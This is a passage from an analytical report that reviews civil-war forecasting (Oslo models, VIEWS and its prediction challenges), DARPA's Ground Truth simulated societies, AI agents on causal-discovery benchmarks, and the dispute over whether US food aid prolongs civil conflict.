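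*Can We Predict Civil War?* (Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk, 2021) compared the forecasts with what happened up to 2018. If a probability of at least 50% counts as a prediction of war, the model predicted 30% of the wars, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. At a cutoff of 30%, it predicted nearly 70% of them, with a false-positive rate of 3.5%.

These figures are far better than the Task Force model's, mainly because the Oslo model had an easier target. It predicted whether a country would be at war, including in wars that had already begun. Roughly 15% of country-years had conflict when the forecasts were made. At that rate, 1,000 country-years would include 150 with conflict. At the lower cutoff, the model would find about 105 of them and raise about 30 false alarms, so more than three-quarters of its alarms would be right. If only 2% of country-years had conflict, fewer than a third of its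 alarms would be right at the same error rates.

The model failed to predict the 2011 wars in Libya and Syria, which didn't surprise Nygård and colleagues because it had no variables for political upheavals such as the Arab Spring. It correctly predicted that Burkina Faso would see conflict in 2015 and that Sri Lanka's war would be over. The Sri Lanka forecast is less impressive because the army had already defeated the Tamil Tigers in May 2009, so the model only had to predict that war wouldn't return. The model also identified most of the small conflicts that later killed more than 1,000 people in a year, including those in Niger and the Central African Republic. Like the older models, it was much better at predicting where wars would occur than when.

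It also gave the United States about a 10% chance of war every year, a figure that can't be tested against one country's history alone.

Nygård and colleagues conclude that the predictions are good enough to be used to prevent war. They also cite a calculation that UN peacekeepers could have prevented 70% of major wars if the UN had sent them to every one. The scores are good evidence about how well the forecasts identify where war is likely, which is the first half of a prevention policy. They provide no evidence for the 70% figure, which is a claim about the effect of an intervention and would need its own test.

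### How VIEWS works

VIEWS, the early-warning system that PRIO runs with Uppsala University, makes new forecasts every month. Hegre, Allansson and colleagues designed the original system for Africa, but according to Uppsala University's *The VIEWS research consortium*, it now covers every country up to three years ahead, with more detailed forecasts for Africa and the Middle East. The detailed forecasts use grid cells half a degree on each side, or about 55 kilometres near the equator. Each forecast is therefore for a country-month or a cell-month.

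For each unit, VIEWS estimates how many people will die in fighting that involves at least one government. It uses data on past violence, economic and social conditions, climate, geography and political institutions. The forecast combines the outputs of an ensemble of separate models, so that errors peculiar to one model have less influence. A ministry can use such a system to learn that deaths are likely in a district next spring, but not to predict how a food convoy would affect the district, because nobody has designed or tested it for that purpose.

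Conflict forecasts are hard to score because most of the world is at peace in any given month. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that 87% of country-months and 99% of cell-months have no conflict deaths, so a forecast of peace everywhere would be right in the same share of cases.

### The competition on changes in violence

In 2020, the VIEWS team made the task harder by holding a competition to forecast changes in the number of conflict deaths in Africa. Contestants had to submit forecasts by September for each month from October 2020 to March 2021. They also submitted backtests for 2017–2019.

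Whether the competition's forecasts succeeded depends on how they are scored. Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022) report in *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can* that the entries predicted changes better than a baseline model. Hegre and colleagues later wrote that a model that always predicts no change had beaten most of the entries on common measures. It beat every country-level entry on one of the competition's scores, which was based on the absolute size of the error, with a penalty for getting the direction wrong. That score favored the no-change model because the best single guess under absolute error is the median, which is zero when most countries see no change. The judges set that score aside and used squared error, which penalizes large misses more heavily.

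An ensemble of all the entries did better than the average entry but worse than the best ones. Nearly all the country-level models missed the outbreak in Tanzania in October 2020, when Islamic State fighters spread the war in Mozambique across the border. The following month, war broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region and killed more than 1,300 people in a single month. Because the forecasts were scored over only six months, sudden changes in Ethiopia, Mali and Mozambique dominated the results.

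The competition's entries ranked similarly in backtests and live forecasts. This is some reason to trust backtests when independent organisers fix the data and the test period in advance. But the VIEWS team's benchmark did much worse live than in its backtest, and one of the grid-cell models that had ranked low in the backtest was among the best live.

### The 2023/24 challenge

The VIEWS team asked for full probability distributions in its second competition. One forecaster might be certain that a district will have 10 deaths, while another sees a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 99% chance of none. Both expect 10 deaths on average, but only the second forecast would justify preparing for a catastrophe.

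Thirteen teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts. They used data up to April 2024 to predict deaths for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. PRIO (2024) put the forecasts on a public dashboard that showed the scores as new death counts came in. The main measure was a proper scoring rule that compares the whole predicted distribution with the outcome, with lower scores being better.

The organisers also scored several very simple benchmarks. One predicts no deaths anywhere. Another repeats the last recorded month's death count with a little random variation. "Conflictology" takes a country's death counts from the past 12 months and treats each as equally likely to recur. A fourth draws at random from 20 years of records for all countries, so its forecast for Norway is much the same as its forecast for Somalia. The table shows how they scored in backtests at the country level.

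| Benchmark | 2022 | 2023 | Average, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 121.0 | 53.5 | 56.8 |
| Last month repeats | 131.0 | 679.0 | 158.2 |
| Conflictology | 124.0 | 50.4 | 49.4 |
| Random draw from world history | 120.3 | 52.7 | 56.2 |

Conflictology, a rule that anyone could apply with a spreadsheet, has the best average and also did well on live forecasts. PRIO reported that in February 2025, about halfway through the contest year, it was ahead of every contestant at both the country and the grid-cell level. Its closest rival at the country level was David Randahl and Johan Vegelius's model from *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), which sorts countries into states of conflict by their recent deaths and estimates how likely each state is to lead to another. A statistical count model by Patrick Brandt was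 close behind. Other teams used news reports, data on armed groups and the same type of neural network that underlies language models, but they also trailed Conflictology.

At the grid-cell level, the strongest challengers were the models in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports that the VIEWS team's evaluation of the live forecasts ranked these models first among all the contributions. That ranking only compares contestants with each other, so it doesn't establish that the models beat Conflictology. In the paper's backtests, the main model had beaten Conflictology in all six years from 2018 to 2023, so a ministry that had seen only the backtests would have expected it to be ahead in February as well. Half a year is a short test, but nobody could have tuned a model to pass it.

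In the same backtests, Mittermaier and colleagues first predict whether a cell will have any deaths. Logistic regression did this two to three times worse than their tree-based machine-learning methods. The country-level studies, with a hundred or so onsets, found no such gap. Flexible methods may have enough data to be worth using when they can learn from over four million cell-months.

The forecasts scored only modestly better than a forecast of no deaths anywhere, by about 10% in 2018–2020 and between 1% and 4% in 2021–2023. Simulations showed that such small differences in score can reflect large differences in quality, because almost every cell is peaceful and easy to predict. This is plausible, but it also means that a ministry can learn little from the score alone about how useful a forecast is.

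### What simple rules miss

Conflictology works as long as wars continue much as before. The data for the 2022 backtest stopped in October 2021, four months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so conflictology would have predicted another year of low-level fighting in the country's east. It would also have missed the war that began in Sudan in April 2023, for the same reason. Over 2022, it did slightly worse than predicting no deaths anywhere, and the best of the four benchmarks used no information about individual countries.

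The ends of wars are also hard to forecast. The score of 679 in the table is for a rule that assumed every month of 2023 would look like October 2022. Most of that score probably comes from Ethiopia, where October was one of the last months of an extremely deadly offensive in Tigray and the two sides signed a truce in early November.

Annual forecasts from VIEWS rank countries fairly well. PRIO (2025) reports that the forecasts correctly identified six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven in 2024. Most large wars last longer than a year, so to judge these results a ministry would want to know how many of the countries it could have identified by copying the previous year's list.

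The next table compares the number of deaths the system forecast for 2026 with the number recorded for 2025 by the time PRIO published the forecasts late that year.

| | Recorded so far in 2025 | Forecast for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 59,600 | 28,300 |
| Palestine/Israel | 14,000 | 7,700 |
| Sudan | 7,200 | 4,300 |

PRIO explains that the forecasts allow for wars ending, that the Gaza ceasefire of October 2025 lowered one of the forecasts, and that VIEWS tends to be conservative. An average can also be far from any likely outcome. If a war has an even chance of stopping on New Year's Day or of killing 60,000 people over the year, the mean forecast is 30,000. A relief agency needs the whole distribution, because preparing for 30,000 deaths would be wrong in either case.

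The forecast for Sudan more than doubled in a single month as the fighting got worse. Håvard Hegre, who leads the VIEWS team, called it a clear warning bell. The forecast was useful to an agency planning next year's budget, but it rose after the violence did, too late to help a mediator who wanted to arrive before the fighting escalated.

### Newer models tested against VIEWS

VIEWS has become the benchmark for new models. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) introduces ShapeFinder, which looks for patterns in how deaths spread over space and time. Its main example is the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 grid cells, ShapeFinder predicted this for 8 cells, and the actual number was 7 cells. The VIEWS forecast resembled the previous year's violence, but with the risk spread into the cells around each hot spot.

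Some of that blur may be reasonable, because a forecaster who expects fighting to spread to one of four neighbouring cells, but doesn't know which, should raise the estimate for all four. A count of cells also doesn't show whether ShapeFinder picked the right ones. The comparison is uneven too, because VIEWS published its forecasts before the events, whereas ShapeFinder's designers could choose their method and example afterwards.

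The same applies to *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which uses VIEWS as its benchmark for August 2024 to July 2025. Such comparisons also depend heavily on a few wars. In the paper's test data, 77 countries had at least one conflict death that year, but Ukraine had 57,166, more than three times as many as any other country. A model that is slightly better on Ukraine can therefore have a lower total error even if it is worse almost everywhere else.

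None of these systems reliably predicts how deadly a conflict will become from the usual risk factors, such as poverty or weak institutions. According to Mittermaier and colleagues, data on most of these factors change too slowly, arrive too late or don't exist for small areas. That often leaves past violence as the only detailed predictor. Their model estimates the number of deaths separately from the chance of any deaths, partly because the two may have different causes. It captured the general level of violence well in most places, but the rises and falls it predicted rarely matched the real ones. In one cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, it put the chance of any deaths below 1%, but a significant number of people died.

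### The hard problem

Mueller and Rauh call predicting conflict in previously peaceful countries the "hard problem". Recent violence is the most useful predictor and makes the risk easy to see. Where there has been none, forecasters lack that predictor and also face a much lower base rate, which alone makes forecasting much harder.

If a model has 80% sensitivity and specificity, half of its alarms will be right in countries that have just come out of a war and have a 20% chance of relapse. In countries with a long peace and a 1% chance of war, only about one in 26 will be right, even with the same sensitivity and specificity. In practice the model will usually be less accurate in these countries, because there is no recent fighting to base a forecast on.

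Mueller and Rauh reported a hit rate of almost 90% in VoxEU, but some of the outbreaks their model caught must have been small wars growing into large ones, which are easier to predict than wars that start from peace. They defined a civil war as a conflict with at least 1,000 battle deaths, and one of the model's inputs was whether a conflict with at least 25 was already under way.

In The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026), Corrado Scognamillo of the UN Development Programme's crisis-risk unit says his team finds three public models, including VIEWS, useful only once conflict has begun. He considers all the models unreliable for the hard problem of predicting new conflicts. He thinks the data often miss what sets off a crisis. For example, a change in how people see inequality may matter more than a rise in inequality.

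Governments could wait until fighting starts before intervening, and Mueller and Rauh suspect that many do. They estimate that waiting reduces the number of interventions for each war prevented from five to three. They consider that too small a gain, because a war is much harder to stop than to prevent. In both figures, they assume that policymakers who have been warned know how to deal with the risk. They concede in a footnote that it is less clear that policymakers know what to do than that they care.

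## Experiments in artificial societies with known causes

Nobody has the true causal graph of a real country, so researchers can't check a proposed graph as they would check a predicted war against the news. Accurate predictions don't show that the graph is right, because a wrong model can still predict well.

In DARPA's Ground Truth programme, researchers studied simulated societies that other people had programmed. The builders of each simulation could list every true causal link in it. They could also run the same month twice, once with a policy and once without. *What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?* (Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues, 2022) reports how well the researchers did.

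### Four worlds and three rounds

Four teams each built a world. In the urban life world, people went to work, ate out, made friends and caught diseases. In the financial governance world, groups competed for income and regions held elections. The disaster response world put a population in the path of hurricanes. The geopolitical conflict world was a state with an insurgency, food shortages and popular unrest, which makes it the closest of the four to the ministry's border region. None of the worlds copied a real place. *Groups, governance, and greed* (Rager, 2021) describes using social theories as inspiration for the financial world rather than trying to replicate them.

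Two research teams, led by the University of Chicago and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, studied all four worlds. They began with a package of data and could request more, for example by surveying the simulated people or running an experiment on them. Evaluators passed every question and answer between the research teams and the worlds' builders so that the builders couldn't give away the rules.

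Each round had three tests. The teams first submitted a causal graph, then answered questions about the future, including what-if questions, and finally recommended actions, which the builders carried out in the simulation. In the first round, the evaluators limited the data to roughly what a social scientist could collect in real life, which the teams found very frustrating. According to *DARPA Ground Truth Program Overview* (Naugle, 2020), the worlds stayed almost the same in the second round, but the teams could get much more data. In the third round, the worlds were more complex, and the teams received complete data for the prediction and prescription tests.

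### How to score a causal graph

Naugle's overview illustrates a true graph with a classic model of segregation by the economist Thomas Schelling. People of two colours live on a grid, and anyone with too few neighbours of the same colour moves to an empty square. The graph has five nodes: a person's location, the number of similar neighbours, the number of other neighbours, the total number of neighbours, and whether the person is happy. The model's rules give seven arrows:

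- location → similar neighbours, and location → other neighbours
- similar neighbours → total neighbours, and other neighbours → total neighbours
- similar neighbours → happy, and total neighbours → happy
- happy → location

The share of similar neighbours that people want isn't a node, because it never changes.

Suppose a researcher finds location, similar neighbours and happiness, wrongly adds income, and submits five arrows.

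| Submitted arrow | In the true graph? |
|---|---|
| location → similar neighbours | Yes |
| similar neighbours → happy | Yes |
| location → happy | No, the effect passes through the neighbours |
| similar neighbours → location | No, the effect passes through happiness |
| income → location | No, nobody in this world has an income |

Three of the four submitted nodes are real, so node precision is 0.75. The researcher found three of the five true nodes, so node recall is 0.6. Edge precision is 2/5, or 0.4, and edge recall is 2/7, or about 0.29. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, 2PR / (P + R), which is 0.33 for the edges.

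Missing a node also means missing every arrow attached to it. Even if this researcher had drawn all the arrows between the three real nodes correctly, edge recall would have been only 3/7.

The score is harsh on two of the three wrong arrows, which are true as interventional claims. Moving someone to a new square does change whether they are happy, but only indirectly. The score is also lenient, because it ignores the sign and size of an effect. A researcher who believed that similar neighbours made people unhappy would get full credit for that arrow, although any advice based on it would be backwards.

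### What the teams got right

Both teams were better at finding variables (nodes) than at working out how they affected each other (edges). Across all worlds and rounds, node precision ranged from 0.5 to 1 and node recall from 0.06 to 0.62. Edge precision ranged from 0 to 0.43 and edge recall from 0 to 0.27. Even at their best, the teams submitted more false edges than true ones and missed almost three-quarters of the edges that existed.

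This is probably still better than guessing. An invented world with 50 variables has 50 × 49 = 2,450 possible arrows. If 100 of them are real, about 4% of arrows drawn at random will be right.

The prediction and prescription scores are the share of questions that a team answered acceptably. Prediction scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.75 and prescription scores from 0.25 to 1. The table shows the final round.

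| World | Team | Edge precision | Prediction | Prescription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban life | Chicago | 0.19 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Urban life | Johns Hopkins | 0.26 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Financial governance | Chicago | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Financial governance | Johns Hopkins | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Disaster response | Chicago | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Disaster response | Johns Hopkins | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
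| Geopolitical conflict | Chicago | 0.02 | not scored | not scored |
| Geopolitical conflict | Johns Hopkins | 0.09 | not scored | not scored |

The geopolitical world, the only one about armed conflict, has no prediction or prescription scores in any round because of a problem with the simulation's results. The programme therefore has no evidence on prescription for the kind of problem the ministry faces. The Chicago team's worst graphs were also of this world, and none of the arrows the team drew there in the first two rounds was right.

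Scores from different worlds aren't comparable, because each world had its own questions. The perfect scores in the urban world may partly reflect easier questions. A prescription score of 0.66 is also hard to judge without knowing what random actions would have scored. Some questions only required an action to push an outcome in the desired direction, and a random action might do that half the time.

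### What went with success

Naugle and colleagues had expected the teams to do worse in more complex worlds and better with more data or a better causal graph. The results didn't strongly support any of these three expectations.

The teams' graphs and predictions scored better in more complex worlds, probably because the worlds grew more complex over the same rounds in which the teams gained data and experience. The amount of data a team collected had no significant correlation with its scores, but this is weak evidence that data don't matter. Excluding the geopolitical world left only 18 prediction scores (two teams, three worlds and three rounds). With so few scores, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be statistically significant, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate benefit from extra data.

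The quality of a team's causal graph explained 1% of the variance in its prediction scores and 9% in its prescription scores. But the teams said they had largely ignored their graphs when they made predictions and recommendations, so the programme barely tested whether using a graph helps. It also didn't test a good graph, since no team ever got half its arrows right.

Naugle and colleagues used a statistical procedure to build a model from 22 candidate factors of every kind. The resulting model used four factors and explained 66% of the variance in prescription. One of the four was how well a team had identified the nodes, and without it the model explained far less. The researchers take this as a sign that causal understanding helps when combined with other factors. That may be true, but searching 22 candidates to fit only 18 results can produce a strong pattern from noise.

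### How a poor graph can lead to good advice

In the urban world, both teams got perfect prescription scores in the second and third rounds, although only about a fifth to a quarter of the arrows in their graphs were right. In the second round, the Johns Hopkins team gave acceptable answers to all of the prescription questions but only 4% of the prediction questions.

One reason is that a decision depends on a few arrows, while the graph score counts all of them equally. Graziul, Belikov and colleagues (2022), reporting on the Chicago team's own work in *Does big data serve policy?*, found that hunting for every arrow mostly distracted them from the biggest influences on an outcome, and that explaining, predicting and prescribing were only loosely related. In the last round, their model of the urban world predicted less well than they had hoped, but they could still choose good policies using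 logic and rough estimates of how well each available policy worked.

An adviser also doesn't need to know the steps between a cause and its effect. The ministry wants to know whether food aid reduces violence. If it does, a graph that leaves out anger and draws an arrow straight from prices to recruitment scores lower but supports the same decision.

The third reason is that the teams could sometimes try an action before recommending it. In one urban test, they had to pick the 200 people who would form the most friendships if everyone else disappeared. A random group averaged 5.05 friends each. The builders let the Chicago team try out four groups first:

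- A group with the same mix of age, education and income as the population, based on the sociological finding that people befriend others like themselves, averaged 6.15.
- A group chosen to show how other features, such as location, affected friendships averaged 5.87.
- A group chosen for living near each other averaged 6.36.
- A group chosen from clusters of homes whose residents already had many friends averaged 15.04.

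The team adjusted the fourth group slightly and submitted it, and the result was 14.10, nearly three times the random figure. If they had submitted their first idea untested, they would have gained about one friend per person. They could use the trial runs to decide which idea to keep, without relying on their causal graph.

A ministry cannot first test an intervention on a copy of the border region. It can run a pilot in some districts, but a pilot is slow, costs money, and puts people's lives at stake. The urban results are therefore a good reason not to reject an AI system's advice merely because parts of its graph are wrong, but a much weaker reason to trust untried advice. The evaluators also scored actions against the stated goal, so they may not have counted harm outside that goal, such as looting on the aid route.

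Over the three rounds in the financial world, the Chicago team's edge precision rose from 0.08 to 0.20 to 0.34, while its prescription score fell from 0.67 to 0.50 to 0.33. The questions changed between rounds, so this doesn't show that better graphs made the advice worse. But a ministry that chose advisers by the accuracy of their graphs would have been misled.

### Why big data failed without context

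By the end, the Chicago team had hundreds of gigabytes of data but still misunderstood important parts of the artificial worlds. Graziul and colleagues attribute much of this to the team not knowing what the data referred to.

The urban data recorded whether each person "has Child", from which the researchers wrongly inferred that there must be families. The label meant only that the person had higher expenses. The builders renamed variables in the second round to prevent such mistakes. The researchers also never discovered that the urban world had a separate process for eating, because restaurant visits seemed to explain hunger well enough. That process was crucial to how disease spread in the third round.

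The researchers' training also misled them. Sociologists know that people seek out friends like themselves, but in the urban world people chose places they liked and befriended whoever was there. The two processes produce similar friendships but imply different policies, because under the second a planner could change who meets whom by moving a café. In the geopolitical world, the researchers assumed that people pursued stable goals, but those goals shifted with people's experiences and surroundings. The researchers found this world fairly intuitive once its builders revealed the rules. They think interviews with its inhabitants would have shown them their mistake, but the simulated inhabitants couldn't be usefully interviewed.

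Experiments didn't solve the team's problem either. An experimenter has to know which factor to vary and which to hold constant, and the team had little idea until near the end. Requests also took a long time to come back, so a badly chosen experiment wasted a lot of time. The team had plenty of hypotheses. It put the problem to a crowdsourcing site, where 686 people registered, and received suggestions ranging from boredom to volcanic eruptions. A language model could now produce such a list in seconds, but someone would still have to find out which suggestions were true.

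An AI system that infers causal arrows from variable names is likely to make the "has Child" mistake too. Names in real data are more informative than names in an invented world, but they can mislead in similar ways. A column headed "ceasefire" may record signed agreements or months without reported fighting, and the two would need different arrows. The ministry should give the system the data collectors' definitions and have someone who knows the region check how it has interpreted them.

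### Causal discovery algorithms

A causal discovery algorithm infers arrows from patterns in data, often by checking which correlations disappear when other variables are held constant. It has no preconceptions about friendship or families, so it might seem a good remedy for the Chicago team's problems. But some graphs are impossible to tell apart from observations alone. Consider three accounts of the border region:

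- prices → anger → recruitment
- recruitment → anger → prices
- prices ← anger → recruitment

All three models imply that food prices, anger and recruitment rise and fall together, and that prices and recruitment are unrelated among places with equal anger. They would fit equally well however much more data we collected, but cheaper food would reduce recruitment only in the first.

The programme's third research team, at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, tested a range of these algorithms on data from the first round. It ran them on the data that each of the other teams had collected, and then on all the data the simulations had produced (Volkova, Arendt and colleagues, 2023, *Explaining and predicting human behavior and social dynamics in simulated virtual worlds*). The table gives edge precision followed by edge recall.

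| World | Chicago's data | Johns Hopkins's data | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban life | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.02 / 0 | 0.04 / 0.06 |
| Financial governance | 0.06 / 0.03 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.03 / 0.02 |
| Disaster response | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.12 / 0.16 | 0.28 / 0.26 |
| Geopolitical conflict | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.01 / 0.10 |

Using the full data roughly doubled the algorithms' precision in the disaster world and halved it in the financial one. Volkova and colleagues conclude that the algorithms aren't designed to use very large amounts of data. They also found that the algorithms did badly when an unmeasured factor affected several measured ones. Methods that worked in one world often failed in another, and results changed with the sample.

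The original teams matched or beat the algorithms' edge precision in every world with the same data. In the financial world, for example, the Johns Hopkins team reached 0.43, compared with 0.06 for the algorithms. Human judgement was often wrong, but it seems to have added something the algorithms lacked.

### How far the results carry over to real societies

Real societies are far more complicated than these simulations, which suggests that researchers would be even worse at drawing causal graphs of them. In the simulations, for instance, people knew what time it was and hurricanes followed fixed rules. The programme involved only two full teams, using methods from around 2020, and another pair might have done much better or worse.

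On the other hand, researchers who study a real country can talk to its people and read its history. The Chicago team lacked this knowledge, so its scores aren't an upper limit on what a well-informed analyst could do. Language models also supply some of this background, though much more for some countries than others.

A simulated world may also favour methods that resemble its own code. The Chicago team tried to model the spread of disease with neural networks designed for social network data, but these never performed as well as a simple textbook model that tracks how many people are susceptible, infected and recovered. The team later learned that the world's builders had used a similar model. An AI system that has read thousands of simulation programs might likewise do well by guessing what a programmer would write, which would not help it in a real border region.

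### AI agents in hidden worlds

Researchers now test AI agents in smaller simulated worlds, where a program sets the true causes and hides them from the agent. They have again found that agents can give right answers without identifying the right causes. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2, using observations alone, solved 92% of tasks in worlds with six variables, but its F1 score for the causal arrows it drew was only 0.47.

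F1 scores should be compared with the score from guessing. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) report scores of 0.32 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.23 for GPT-5.4, against 0.43 for a classical algorithm that could also choose experiments. A random graph scored 0.24, because the true graphs had so many arrows that guesses often hit one. The language models' main error was drawing too many arrows. Both models are now out of date, and Deb and colleagues present the results as an audit of their benchmark rather than a verdict on AI.

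The agents' main weakness seems to be gathering evidence. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models a budget for observations and experiments, and named the variables with random strings so that the names contained no clues. It traced 94.5% of the errors to agents that drew conclusions before they had adequate evidence. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given experiments that changed one possible cause and held the others fixed, it found exactly the right direct causes in 14 of 15 worlds. That fell to 9 of 15 when the other variables were free to respond, which could make indirect causes look direct.

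A budget 125 times larger raised the agents' success rate from 17% to 78%. More data may have helped here, unlike in the Ground Truth worlds, because the agents could see every variable and all the effects followed simple linear equations. Even with the largest budget, agents ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of episodes. They succeeded mostly by trying more things, which a ministry can't do with a border region.

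*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the ministry's question because it scores the recommended action separately from the causal account. An agent has 15 experiments to find out why a production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, is failing and how to fix it. Chen and colleagues assigned each control's causal role at random, so background knowledge was little help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave both a working fix and a sound account in 43% of worlds. Claude Opus 5.5 found a working fix in about 36.5% of worlds but gave both in only 17%, so roughly half of its working fixes came with a faulty explanation. Agents that happened to test a working fix almost always recommended it, much as the Chicago team did with its fourth group.

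Nearly every model failed at two kinds of world. In one, two independent causes both needed fixing. In the other, a treatment helped one subgroup and harmed another, and a second cause also needed fixing. GPT-6 Astra fixed 6% of each kind. Food aid would pose the second kind of problem if it calmed most districts but gave militias in a few something to fight over. Chen and colleagues give a harmful recommendation the same score as doing nothing, so a ministry can't tell from their results how often an agent's advice would have made things worse.

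## Policy trials and natural experiments

The builders of an artificial world can look up what an action would have changed, but in a real country the closest substitute is a policy trial. Suppose the ministry sends food aid to 100 of 200 districts, chosen by lottery, and counts violent incidents in all 200 a year later. Because the choice was random, the ministry can estimate the effect of the aid by comparing the two groups, without first drawing a causal graph of the region.

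To see what the lottery does, give each district two possible outcomes, Y(1) with the action and Y(0) without it. We only ever see one of them. Let D = 1 for places that got the action and D = 0 for the rest, and let E stand for an average. The raw gap between the two groups is then

E[Y | D=1] − E[Y | D=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D=1] + (E[Y(0) | D=1] − E[Y(0) | D=0]).

The first term on the right-hand side is the effect on the places that got the action, and the part in round brackets is the gap that would have existed without it. In the invented peacekeeping example, peacekeepers cut violence by 18 points in the districts they went to. This is more than the countrywide average of 15 because most went to tense districts, where they helped most. But those districts would have had 36 points more violence than the others without peacekeepers, so the raw comparison showed 18 points more violence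 where peacekeepers went.

A lottery makes the bracketed part zero on average, though chance leaves some of it in any single trial. If a lottery had assigned peacekeepers to 100 of those 200 districts, the estimated fall of 15 points would have had a margin of error of almost 14 points. Even a trial covering the whole country could barely have established the direction of the effect. Trials can also mislead if the groups affect each other. If aid pushes militias into the districts without it, violence falls in one group and rises in the other, which makes the aid look more effective than it is.

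Governments rarely choose at random where to try a remedy for war. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, in which an accident or an arbitrary rule decided which places got the remedy, roughly as a lottery would have. They have to argue that the choice was close to random, and they can be wrong about that.

### The food aid dispute

*US Food Aid and Civil Conflict* (Nunn and Qian, 2014), a well-known study of the ministry's question about food aid, concluded that American food aid prolongs civil wars. Aid workers had long described armed groups taxing or stealing convoys, and reported losses in Somalia in the early 1990s ranged from 20% to 80% of shipments. Such accounts can't establish the average effect. Neither can a simple comparison of countries that receive more and less aid, because donors may send more food to countries at war or hold it back from them. An ordinary regression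 on 125 countries from 1971 to 2006 showed almost no relationship between food aid and conflict.

Nunn and Qian needed an instrument, something that changes how much aid a country gets but can't affect its wars in any other way. They chose the American wheat harvest. The US government bought wheat from farmers at a set price, built up reserves after good harvests, and shipped much of the surplus abroad the following year. Good weather in Kansas therefore meant more food aid, for reasons unrelated to wars in the countries that received it.

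The study multiplied each harvest by the share of years in which a country had received American food aid. A big harvest should matter a lot for Haiti, which received aid every year, and not at all for Argentina, which never did. This made it possible to compare regular and rare recipients after good and bad harvests, while removing the effects of anything that affected a whole region in the same year.

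In a country that received aid every year, an extra million tonnes of American wheat meant about 3,580 more tonnes of aid the next year and a rise of 0.91 percentage points in the chance of civil conflict. Dividing 0.91 by 3.58 gives the estimate of about 0.25 points per 1,000 tonnes of aid. For a country with average aid, 10% more food aid would add 0.7 points to an average risk of 17.6%. The aid seemed to lengthen small conflicts and had little effect on whether new ones began.

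Nunn and Qian also ran placebo tests, replacing wheat with ten crops that the United States grows but never shipped as food aid, such as oranges, lettuce and onions. If harvests affected foreign wars only through aid, these crops should have shown no effect, and none had a positive, statistically significant one. But this is less reassuring than it sounds, because on a common scale the estimate was 0.45 for wheat and −0.43 for watermelons. The watermelon estimate wasn't statistically significant, but it shows how large a meaningless relationship can get with 36 harvests.

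Christian and Barrett (2022) argued in *Spurious Regressions and Panel IV Estimation* that Nunn and Qian's wheat result could be meaningless too. Nunn and Qian had in effect treated every year as a new experiment, but wheat production, food aid and conflict all change slowly, and all three rose and then fell over the period. If a cycle takes decades, 36 years of data may contain only one or two real comparisons.

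Worldwide sales of music cassettes followed the same hump. Christian and Barrett used them in place of the wheat harvest, in a simpler version of the analysis that didn't separate regular from rare recipients. With cassette sales, food aid appeared to increase conflict, and the estimate was more precise than with wheat. As they acknowledge, anyone who tries enough variables will find a silly one that fits, so this doesn't prove that the original result was false, but it does show that the standard checks can't distinguish a real instrument from a shared trend. The placebo crops would have exposed the problem only if their harvests had also followed the hump.

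A little algebra explains why the error tends to go in one direction. Suppose food aid has no effect on conflict, but donors send more of it to countries at war:

conflict = ψτ  
aid = α × conflict + χZ

Here τ is the worldwide rise and fall of conflict, ψ is how strongly it affects the recipient countries, α is how strongly conflict attracts aid, Z is the harvest, and χ is how strongly the harvest drives aid. Let c measure how closely the harvest happens to track τ. The method then gives

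estimate = ψc / (αψc + χ).

The right answer is zero, and the method gives zero if c is zero. But if c isn't zero and the harvest has little influence on aid, the estimate approaches 1/α. Because c cancels out, the estimate is positive whether the harvest and conflict rose together or moved in opposite directions. The researcher would mistake the reciprocal of conflict's effect on aid for aid's effect on conflict.

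To check this on the real data, Christian and Barrett replaced the harvest with 1,000 randomly drifting series. None could have affected aid, so a sound method should have given a negative estimate about half the time. Even with Nunn and Qian's comparison of regular and rare recipients, only 24% of the estimates were negative. The comparison didn't help because the hump in conflict appeared among regular recipients but not among the rarest ones. Bellemare (2017), in *'Metrics Monday*, quotes an early version of the critique, which reported that the bias toward a harmful effect could persist even if food aid reduced conflict.

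The usual remedy is to analyse changes from one year to the next, which removes slow trends. When Christian and Barrett did this in the simpler version, the estimate was about as large as the original but negative, and it was no longer statistically significant, so it isn't good evidence that food aid calms wars. This method can also discard real effects that build up slowly, as the effect of feeding an army might. Christian and Barrett accept that a slow effect is possible, but think it would need a theory of why it appears only in the long-run trend.

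Others have defended or attacked the original finding on different grounds. FORRT's *US Food Aid and Civil Conflict*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a 2016 study in which Chu and colleagues reproduced the result and called it robust. That study was too early to be a reply to Christian and Barrett's objection. Meyerhoff (2014), in *Crunching the Numbers on Climate Change, Conflict, and Food Aid*, describes a brief in which the US aid agency, USAID, disputed the finding after dropping the years 1971 to 1974, when the wheat data were patchy, and making one other change. USAID helped run the programme, so it had a stake in the answer. The University of Kansas' *Adverse effects of humanitarian food aid disputed in new study* (2019) reports on an article in which the economist Sébastien Mary concluded that food aid makes civil conflicts rarer and shorter.

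The sign of the average effect is still unknown. The ministry shouldn't hold back its trucks on the basis of the 2014 estimate, but the dispute also provides no strong evidence that sending them would help.

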